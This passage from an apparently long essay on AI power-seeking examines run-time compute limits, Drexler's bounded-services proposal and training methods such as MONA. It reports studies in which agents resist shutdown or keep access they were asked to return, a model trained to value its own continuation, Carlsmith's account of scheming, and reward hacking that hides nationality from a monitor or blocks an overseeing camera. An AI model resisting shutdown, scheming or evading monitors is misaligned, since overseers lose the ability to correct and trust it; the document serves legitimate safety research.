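The agent's surroundings affect p a great deal. If a file that the agent has to read contains an administrator's password, the agent can easily think of using it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the situation can prompt an idea. It tested 15 AI models as agents in 142 simulated scenarios, in which a person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. In most scenarios, the agent learned that the step its user needed would lead to its permanent removal. In some variants, it would only be restricted and would keep its data. The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, mentioned its own survival in 4% of episodes when it faced only restriction, and in 45–67% under every other condition. Changing a few sentences made the subject more than ten times as common,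 although mentioning survival is not the same as planning for it.

Tests can make p high by design. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a well-known 2025 experiment on 16 models, in which a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The review suggests that the models may have been solving the problem they were given. Such an experiment can show what a model does with an obvious opportunity, but not much about how often it would find one in everyday work.

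The text that a language model learns from also affects p. Stories about machines that escape, manuals on computer security and histories of political coups all describe ways of gaining power. A model trained on them doesn't have to invent the idea of copying itself to another server. A service built on such a model therefore probably has the knowledge that Drexler expects developers to leave out.

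Later training also forms habits of thought. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a language model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, the model is asked "Are you alive?" and replies that it isn't alive biologically, then explains why it should keep running. The habit carried over to 36 new scenarios. In one, the model worked on a university help desk during a change of account system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the change. Training on similar answers that still recommended keeping the system, but without the first-person concern, had a weaker effect.

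Training can also lower p. A coding agent may think about code because training shaped it to do so, much as an experienced chess player sees good moves without considering most of the legal ones. If asked whether controlling more computers would help it finish a program, the agent might well say yes. But that idea needn't occur to it while it is fixing a web page, and it needn't act on the idea if it does. On this account, the agent takes the kinds of steps that worked in training rather than searching all possible plans for the one most likely to succeed.

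Critics reply that power is useful because of how the world works, however a system searches. A sufficiently capable system should therefore find power-seeking strategies eventually, and competitors may build systems that search more widely. The argument from habit is most convincing for routine work, where familiar steps are enough, and less convincing when those steps fail and the agent has to try something new. It also implies that the protection comes from training, so a company that relies on it should worry more about changes to training than about a larger run-time budget.

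### Finding a plan is not choosing it

An agent that finds a power-seeking plan may still reject it. If agents find such a plan in a thousand out of a million tasks and reject it 99% of the time, they carry it out ten times. Making agents less likely to choose such a plan is therefore as useful as making them less likely to find one.

Zhang and colleagues had access to the reasoning of three models, so they could compare what each model considered with what it did. They counted an agent as showing self-preservation if it tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, including by objecting before it complied.

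| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the agent's survival | 50% | 97% | 74% |
| Agent showed self-preservation | 34% | 29% | 48% |
| Same, when the reasoning mentioned survival without dismissing it | 59% | 71% | 73% |
| Same, when the reasoning dismissed survival as a reason | 18% | 20% | 14% |

Kimi K3 mentioned its survival in almost every episode, but showed self-preservation in fewer than a third. For all three models, self-preservation was much less common when the reasoning dismissed survival as a reason. This doesn't prove that the dismissal caused the better behaviour, since the same training could produce both. (The figures for Qwen3.8-27B are also less reliable, because they come from only 54 episodes, most of them based on one scenario.)

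Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that some resistance requires hardly any planning. In the 12 baseline scenarios, the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself, so it could prevent the step by doing nothing. Agents often agreed to the step, then went back to other work or let the conversation end. In 82% of the cases where agents showed self-preservation, the step never happened. When the researchers instead scheduled the step to happen automatically, agents that showed self-preservation stopped it less than half the time.

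Self-preservation was most common in the type of decision where the person asked the agent to give up access or computing power, occurring in 69% of episodes. An agent that keeps access it should return is seeking power, and it doesn't need a clever plan to do so. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may just have been bad at finishing the task. But the time and compute needed for planning give little protection here, because stalling can take less work than complying. Making access expire automatically would help more than limiting how much the agent can reason.

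### Does longer reasoning change behaviour?

A larger reasoning budget can make a power-seeking plan easier to find, because the agent can consider more plans. But the agent can also use the extra reasoning to notice what is wrong with a plan. Experiments with language models have found effects in both directions.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues varied how long models reasoned before answering questions about being switched off. In a typical question, they told the model that its developers had decided to unplug it after building a better assistant, and asked whether it was okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

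Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any concern for its survival when it had no extended reasoning. When it had a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop helping people, though it also questioned whether this feeling was real or simulated. Gema and colleagues found mostly flat or unclear trends on their other safety tests and concluded that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model and the task. The models only answered questions and had no tools to resist a shutdown, so the results concern what they said about survival and don't show that longer reasoning led them to a plan.

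*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning had the opposite effect. The researchers asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice from the same performance figures, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model favoured itself both times, recommending that the company keep the current system when in the first role and replace it when in the second.

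With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b did this in 69.8% of scenarios. The rate fell to 54.8% at medium effort and 37.9% at high effort. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6% without extended reasoning to 41.6% with it. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model compare the figures separately from the role it is playing. In many cases the new system was less than 2% better, so a model could easily argue for either system. The models favoured themselves most often when the difference was small.

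But a model that reasons for longer may be more likely to realize that it is being tested. When the researchers told a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate of favouring itself fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for the version without extended reasoning hardly changed. Some of the improvement could therefore come from working out which answer the testers want. However, awareness of a test doesn't always have this effect. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K3's reasoning included a statement that the episode was probably a test 95% of the time, and the model still showed self-preservation in 29% of episodes.

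Long plans also require consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They divided a model's error into bias, its tendency towards a particular wrong result, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes follow no pattern scores 1. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, failures were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

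By contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. An attempt may run long because the model is struggling, whereas a larger budget gives the model more room to correct mistakes. The results therefore don't mean that letting an agent think for longer would make it less consistent, and so less able to carry out a long scheme.

Incoherence would make an elaborate plan harder to complete. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of success and the agent can't correct mistakes, the whole plan has about a 12% chance. But incoherence does little to prevent a short plan, particularly over many tasks, because the agent has to succeed only once. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with well-defined targets, where they thought the training goals were reasonably sound. They warn that when developers specify the goal badly, which is the case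 Drexler's critics worry about most, consistent errors could dominate as models improve.

None of these experiments measured how many plans a model considered or what share of those plans would have gained it power. Their results on longer reasoning concern answers to questions, coding errors and choices between two systems, so they don't show how a larger budget would affect a capable agent's search for resources.

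### Agents that don't fully optimize

A system with a small planning budget will often miss the best plan, but it may still tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues proved this tendency for ideal optimizers, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that imperfect optimization doesn't remove it by itself.

Their results concern decision rules with adjustable settings, such as the value an agent places on each outcome. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to one outcome, rearranging them leads it to another. In their version of Pac-Man, the player can go left and die, or go right and reach either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, in any order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that always picks the highest-valued outcome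 survives in the other four.

An agent that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random also survives two-thirds of the time. So does a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, averaged over the six orders. The tendency therefore comes from the fact that two of the three outcomes require the player to stay alive, not from skill at optimizing. If there were nine outcomes that required survival, death would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the general result that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

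The random agent also shows that an agent can count as "power-seeking" in these theorems even if it has no plan and would not resist anyone who tried to stop it. An agent that searches a company's network for spare servers is a different kind of problem, even if both agents count as keeping their options open. Thorstad's objection to the earlier theorems, that an agent acts only on the settings it actually has, also applies to these.

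Some rules are not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" rule that chooses death whatever the settings. An agent that always stopped when told to, whatever its task, would be usefully stubborn. But people want general agents they can direct to many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility can produce power-seeking. A company would need an agent whose task it could change freely without changing whether the agent stops when told to.

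The amount of planning required still matters, because the Pac-Man example gives the agent its options at the start, while in harder games a training process has to discover them. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to pass deadly traps to reach treasure, and rewards are so rare that AI systems long struggled with it. A training process too weak to reach a distant treasure can't produce an agent that goes there, however large the reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect stronger training to make agents easier to retarget, and so to strengthen the tendency to seek power. This partly supports Drexler, because a system can't take power if it can't find a way to do so, but it also implies that this protection will weaken as systems get better at searching.

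## Do run-time budgets limit the optimization done in training?

A run-time budget limits how much an AI system can work out during a task. It doesn't limit what the system learned in training, which usually involves far more computation than any single run. The system may therefore be able to use a strategy that would take too long to work out during the task, if it learned that strategy in training.

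### Direct and amortized optimization

In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished direct optimization from amortized optimization. Direct optimization means searching at run time for the action that scores best. A chess program does this when it works through its possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those before choosing. Amortized optimization means doing the search during training, so that finding good actions later takes little computation. It is called amortized because the computation done in training is spread over many later uses. A chess program of this kind learns from millions of positions paired with good moves, then produces a move for a new position without searching.

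Let S(x, a) be the score for taking action a in situation x. For every new situation, a direct optimizer calculates

a* = the action a that maximizes S(x, a)

An amortized optimizer uses a function f with adjustable settings φ. Training chooses these settings from a set of situations xᵢ and good actions aᵢ:

φ* = the settings φ that minimize the average of L(aᵢ, f(xᵢ; φ))

L measures how far the function's answer is from the good action. In a new situation x, the system only has to calculate f(x; φ*). That calculation doesn't include the score S, so the system can behave as if it were pursuing a high score without evaluating S.

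### Game programs without their search

The Go program AlphaGo Zero combines search with training. In each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then uses both to explore how the game might continue, and usually settles on a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training run of 40 days and 29 million games.

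They then tested the network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. (A 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.) An earlier AlphaGo, which searched on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion, was rated 3,144. The network alone was almost as strong because it had been trained on the results of so many searches.

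Chess shows the same pattern. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament that included two well-known programs with and without search:

| Program | Rating of the network alone | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to imitate Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on search. Stockfish assessed every legal move in positions from ten million human games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The roughly 15 billion assessments would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. The network learned to predict these assessments and then played at grandmaster level against people online without any search. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that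 nobody has played before. In the tournament, the network was about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced its training data.

A cap that removed all search would therefore weaken these programs a great deal, but they would still play far better than a beginner.

### Five hundred million to one

For language models, the difference in scale can be enormous. Suppose developers use 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which then uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it reads or writes. (That is roughly what a model needs if it uses 100 billion parameters per token.) A run of a million tokens takes

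10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

and the ratio of training to run is

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷) = 5 × 10⁸

Training used 500 million times as much computation as the run. Cutting the run to 100,000 tokens would leave the model fewer tokens for reasoning, but it would not remove anything the model learned in training.

This ratio overstates the problem because most of the training goes into predicting text, not into looking for ways to speed up web pages or get hold of servers. But even if only a millionth of the training computation were relevant to the coding agent's task, that would be 500 times the computation used in the run.

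A small run-time budget therefore limits new search but does little to discourage a system from using strategies it has already learned. The coding agent described earlier needs ten seconds to consider each plan and loses five points for each machine-hour. If one plan in a million would gain it power, finding one from scratch would take about 2,800 machine-hours on average, and the agent would lose about 14,000 points. If training has made the strategy familiar, the agent might think of it in the first ten seconds and lose only about 0.014 points. Every copy of the model could do the same in every later task.

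Whether training would teach such a strategy depends on what the training rewards. An agent that never encounters a spare server in training, or always loses points for taking one, has no reason to learn to take them. The calculation shows only that if an agent does learn this, a run-time budget applies too late to prevent the learning.

### Are learned strategies more predictable?

Millidge thought amortized systems were probably safer overall. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one generalizes from its training data, so its behaviour should stay close to that data. An amortized system also needs many examples to learn an ability, which makes sudden jumps in capability less likely, and developers can shape it by choosing the data as well as the score. Millidge expected advanced AI to combine both kinds of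 optimization but rely mostly on amortization, though he was unsure.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how far such learning carries over. They trained a chess network much like the one that imitated Stockfish, then gave it kinds of positions they had removed from its training data. It nearly always followed the rules. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal. Its strategy adapted less well. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess, fifth when the back-row pieces started in a random order, and last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king.

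This supports Millidge's view of how amortized systems fail. The network kept its habits and lost some of its skill, while its opponents could search for moves that suited the new game. (The random starting order made hardly any difference against opponents on a public chess site. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on remembered patterns.) A coding agent that relies on learned habits might likewise be poor at exploiting a network unlike any it had trained on. But the opportunities that matter for power-seeking are often ordinary. Many companies have idle servers and passwords left in files, and an agent wouldn't need to generalize far to use them.

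How good predictable behaviour is also depends on the training data. In reinforcement learning, much of that data comes from the system's own attempts, and training can reinforce any trick that scores well, including one the developers never noticed. They could study the attempts before releasing the system, which they couldn't do with a plan that first appears during a real task, but there may be millions of attempts.

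Amortized training can also produce something like search inside a network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network without its external search and found that it represented good future moves and used them to choose the present one. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to the fifth and seventh future moves. Millidge had allowed for this possibility but thought powerful search would be hard to fit into the fixed amount of computation a network does for each output. This fixed computation still limits how far ahead a network can look in one pass, but a cap on the number of passes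 would treat a pass that looks ahead the same as one that doesn't.

### Is training itself a bounded task?

Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute answers the worry about heavy optimization in development by arguing that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations has a budget and an end date. Suppose a company asks a development service to build a coding agent with a given set of machines in an acceptably short time. The service can design, train and test the agent without pursuing any open-ended goal in the outside world. The same is true of a second service that improves the first, and of a third that improves the second.

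This is a good answer to the claim that anything capable of so much optimization must have unlimited ambitions, but it is subject to the same conditions as Drexler's argument about other services. A three-month training run is long enough to make acquiring many resources worthwhile, so a development service scored on building the best possible agent could have a use for more machines than the company gave it. More importantly, the argument is about the development process, while the worry about amortization is about the resulting agent, which can go on using what it learned for years after training stops.

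To limit the product, Drexler relies on the pressure for economy, which should lead developers to leave out abilities the task doesn't need. He adds that developers can shape what a system learns by giving it outside tools. A system that can call on an efficient tool during training won't develop the same ability itself, and its later use of the tool will be easy to identify. For example, the coding agent might have to ask a separate service to make any change to the company's network, and that service could record or refuse its requests. Drexler also suggests using a broad and possibly risky learner to develop compact systems that lack the knowledge and goals of a dangerous agent.

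### When off-task abilities pay for themselves

One general model can cost less per task than many narrow ones. If a narrow model for one task costs $1 million to train, and a general model costs $100 million but can do a thousand tasks, the general model costs $100,000 per task. Knowledge of network security is irrelevant to the checkout page, but another customer will pay for it, so the developer has a reason to keep it. A developer trying to economize will leave out an ability only if it isn't worth having across all the tasks the model will do.

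Drexler acknowledged much of this in 2023, when he compared his report with the language models that had appeared since. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but found that a single technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. The 2019 report had argued that combining so many functions in one agent would be unreasonably complicated. He accepted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also noted that cheaper and more capable models tend to increase demand, so total resource use can grow even when each run is efficient.

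Drexler kept the services model. He argued that generality makes specialization easier, because further training or instructions can easily adapt a general model to a narrow role. But a model adapted this way still has its other abilities. In 2025, Drexler wrote that systems carrying out plans should have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability".

Making a model smaller doesn't necessarily make it narrow. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the largest ones, a process called distillation. They learned both to answer directly and to reason at length before answering. Developers could use distillation to pass on only the skills for one task, as Drexler proposed, but customers also want small models that can do many things.

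### Moving reasoning into the weights

Reasoning models combine direct and amortized optimization. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to *HyperThink* (2026), models typically learn to do this through reinforcement learning, and then use extra computation on each new problem. Training teaches the model which lines of thought tend to work, and the model applies them to each problem at run time. A token limit shortens the chain, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training about which steps to try first.

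Long chains are expensive, so developers have a reason to train models to manage without them. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, used two copies of the same model. The "teacher" saw a problem along with a chain of reasoning about it, while the "student" saw only the problem and learned to answer as the teacher would. This moved some of the work from the written chain into the student's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. For a model with four billion parameters, the results were:

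| Version of the model | School mathematics | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without a reasoning chain | 86% correct, 260 tokens | 29% correct, 1,500 tokens |
| Original, with a reasoning chain | 94% correct, 2,300 tokens | 92% correct, 6,000 tokens |
| Trained to do without the whole chain | 92% correct, about 300 tokens | 12% correct, 70 tokens |

In mathematics, the trained model kept most of the benefit of reasoning with about an eighth of the tokens. In graph colouring, however, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Each puzzle needs its own trial and error, and a model that skipped it did worse than before. When Kalwar and colleagues trained the model to skip only part of its reasoning, it used a third to a half fewer tokens than the teacher and solved 4 to 5 percentage points more of the puzzles.

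Saini and Pandey (2026), in *ThinkSwitch*, found a similar effect on 30 competition mathematics questions. They took a model that answers directly and trained it on a reasoning model's answers, with the reasoning removed. Its score rose from 10 to 20, above the reasoning model's original score of 14. With so few questions, the size of the gain is uncertain.

A system can also store the results of earlier work in a page of notes. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, had a coding agent read records of GPT-5.4-mini's past attempts at a type of task and write a short guide to avoiding its usual mistakes. Each guide took one to three dollars' worth of the agent's work. The researchers then gave it to the same model with reasoning switched off:

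| Task | No reasoning | No reasoning, with guide | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 57% | 79% | 71% |
| Retail customer service | 33% | 41% | 35% |
| Spreadsheets | 45% | 56% | 61% |
| Telecom customer service | 19% | 33% | 45% |

In the retail tasks, the model used an average of 565 tokens with the guide and 1,615 with reasoning. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have stopped a typical reasoning run but not a typical run with the guide. Runs with the guide were also more likely to succeed there. But reasoning did better on telecom and spreadsheet tasks. Singh and colleagues attribute this to long chains of steps and one-off details that no fixed guide could anticipate.

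These experiments concern ordinary skills, but they suggest which power-seeking strategies a run-time limit would still restrain. An agent trying to take over a particular company's systems would probably have to work out much of its plan at run time, because many of the details would be specific to that company. General habits, such as keeping access after a job or trying any password it comes across, would fit easily into a model's weights or a page of notes. People can read the notes and delete a bad rule, which is much harder to do with weights.

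A token limit can also become less restrictive without anyone changing it. If developers find that an agent limited to 1,000 tokens can't do a dangerous task, that result applies only to the version they tested, because the next version may have learned to do it in 300.

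## Can training make a system indifferent to what happens after its task?

Drexler's argument from goals depends on a system having a goal that ends with its task, and developers can't write such a goal directly into a neural network. They can only score what the system does over some period and adjust its weights so that it scores better. Suppose a company trains the coding agent in eight-hour episodes and scores each one by the speed of the checkout page at five o'clock. This might produce an agent that cares about the page at five and nothing afterwards, or one that wants the page to be fast every day from now on. Both would spend the eight hours speeding up the page and get the same score, so the score alone wouldn't favour either.

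The two agents would behave differently once they could affect what happens after the deadline. The second agent would have a use for a hidden copy of itself that starts up at six, but the first would not.

### Goals within and beyond the episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it covers consequences later than any that training takes into account. If a training run lasts from January to July, nothing that happens in August can affect how it adjusts the system. The run can't penalize the system for ignoring August, but it can still produce a system that cares about August. Carlsmith compares this to evolution. It has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for their effects on the world in a trillion years, yet some people care about those effects.

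The period that developers call an episode may differ from the period that training covers. Suppose that each day an agent can either take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. If training considers only one day at a time, the agent should learn to take the point. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which agents trained with policy gradients learned to do this. Another method, Q-learning, also did not count rewards from later days, yet some of the agents it trained gave points away almost 90% of the time. Q-learning averages the rewards received with each action. An agent that usually gives points away also usually receives ten from the day before, so giving can come to look like the better choice.

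Even when developers know the true length of the episode, Carlsmith sees several ways for a longer-term goal to arise:

- Goals don't come with time limits. A system that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may simply want someone to solve the problem, whenever that happens.
- A system may not measure time as people do. If it learns to finish within 100 clicks, those clicks could take a minute in training and a month in use.
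- A system that starts with a jumble of habits may later work out what it "really" wants and settle on something long-term. Carlsmith doubts that this is the usual result, since many thoughtful people still care mostly about the near future.
- A system that understands its training might try to score well so that developers leave its goals alone and it can gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming. If scheming earns a higher score than the system's present goal does, training might push the system towards a long-term goal that motivates it.

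Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect that training won't produce long-term goals. Training penalizes such a goal whenever the goal lowers the score. If the maths system spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century, it gets no marks. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, by offering a system a few gold coins now or many after the episode and penalizing it for waiting. A second reason is that training makes small changes, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family could make him care about the distant future. A smaller shift, such as making an AI system care about a slightly longer period, may not immediately improve its score.

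The gold-coin test works best before the system understands that it is in training. Once it does, a system that wants coins later might still take the few coins now, because waiting would lead the developers to change its goal.

Carlsmith personally estimated about a 25% chance that a system would scheme if it was goal-directed, somewhat better than human level, aware of its situation, and trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought training on shorter tasks could lower that chance.

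### Long tasks and long episodes

A company that wants an agent to manage month-long projects might train it on month-long episodes. An agent that cares only about the episode then cares about a whole month, which is long enough to make many resources worth acquiring. Carlsmith points out that such an agent could even have a reason to help seize control of its own rewards, if it would benefit within the month. He also suspects that long episodes make agents more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because they have already learned to think about distant consequences.

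Researchers are working to make training on long tasks more effective. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026), for instance, describes a method for tasks with rare rewards. The agent learns from the start of a failed attempt if that part was still on track.

For a task that takes a year, developers can't wait for the results of thousands of attempts. They might instead reward an agent today for actions that they expect to raise profits over the year. If the agent learns to aim for the profits and not just the developers' approval, they have deliberately given it a goal that extends beyond the training episode. That goal may also differ slightly from the one they intended, since they can't check the distant results.

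People also want AI systems to care about some later effects. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb, even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticizes current training methods for judging responses one at a time and calls for objectives that include delayed and cumulative effects on users.

Carlsmith suggests that people could sometimes supply the foresight themselves. Someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year could ask an AI system for the next step, reward it for how good that step looks, and then ask for another. If the person can recognize good steps they couldn't have thought of, a system with only short-term goals can help with a long-term project.

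### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that works roughly this way, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI ("myopic" means short-sighted). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

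BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize its reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the world outside the room until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward. The design relies on both the room and this bounded objective. The room prevents the agent from using the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ends. If the agent also valued rewards after the episode, it could persuade the operator to do something for it after leaving the room.

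The agent still has to learn that outside events can't help it, and it might learn something else that fits its experience equally well. For example, in every normal episode, the reward the operator types is the same as the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that learns to treat the stored number as its reward might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the number.

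To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. An explanation that keeps track of the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen. The agent gives each explanation a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the amount of memory the explanation needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units of memory make an explanation about a thousand times less likely at the start.

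Cohen and colleagues prove that their agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often, if the true explanation of the world and the true description of the mentor's behavior are among those it considers. With the added assumption that accurate explanations need more memory if they involve the outside world, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually stops relying on such explanations approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof doesn't establish how many episodes this takes or rule out ambition before then. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory.

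Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems could borrow its design, but a practical version could only advise someone in a locked room, so it couldn't edit a live checkout page and watch what happened. It would also have a reason to give convincing advice, which could be wrong if the operator can't tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in another episode for the best argument against a proposal.

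The agent also has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it loses its remaining rewards if the door opens early.

### Judging each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method for agents that act in the world. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of steps that its developers wouldn't want, where no single step would be enough on its own.

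Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

score for an action = immediate reward + approval

The overseer can be a person or an AI model, but has to make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the coding agent takes two steps. In the first, it can either study the page's code or create an administrator account for itself.

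| First step | Immediate reward | Approval | Reward at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the code | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Create the account | 0 | 1 | 50 |

If we ignore discounting, ordinary training adds up each row and favours creating the account by 51 points to 28. MONA compares only the first step, where studying the code scores 8 and creating the account scores 1, so the agent learns to study the code. The overseer only has to see no good reason for creating an account, and doesn't have to work out what the agent would do with it. In principle, MONA makes the agent indifferent to its own next step, which is a stronger condition than indifference to what happens after the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent gains nothing by controlling later rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

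They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same feedback. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at these problems to leave much room for improvement.)

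In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. A monitor that looked for references to nationality caught almost none of this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

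In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended. Giving the agent a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but also helped it finish the task when the overseer's judgments were unreliable.

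MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on whether a separate, unchanging model then made the correct decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its tone. In the coding example, an overseer who tried out both first steps and measured the page would give higher approval to the administrator account.

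The researchers designed these settings to bring out reward hacking. In a post about the work, also titled *MONA*, they describe the settings as "simple but not toy" and say that getting reward hacking to appear took a lot of effort. The experiments are therefore good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive for multi-step cheating, but they don't show how often such cheating arises in ordinary training.

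MONA also has drawbacks. It can't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. It also keeps agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest better monitoring instead.

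A real overseer would also make mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the box-pushing test with one that had learned from examples. In the original researchers' data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA with perfect approval, they never cheated and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer never cheated either, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might help. But an agent that can barely do the task may be too incompetent to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe.

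### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that scoring each step separately doesn't necessarily make an agent plan only one step ahead. If an overseer approves of actions that will be useful over the next year, an agent may get the most approval by planning a year ahead.

He also showed that any approval scheme has an equivalent in ordinary training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Suppose an ordinary, far-sighted agent gets this reward at each step:

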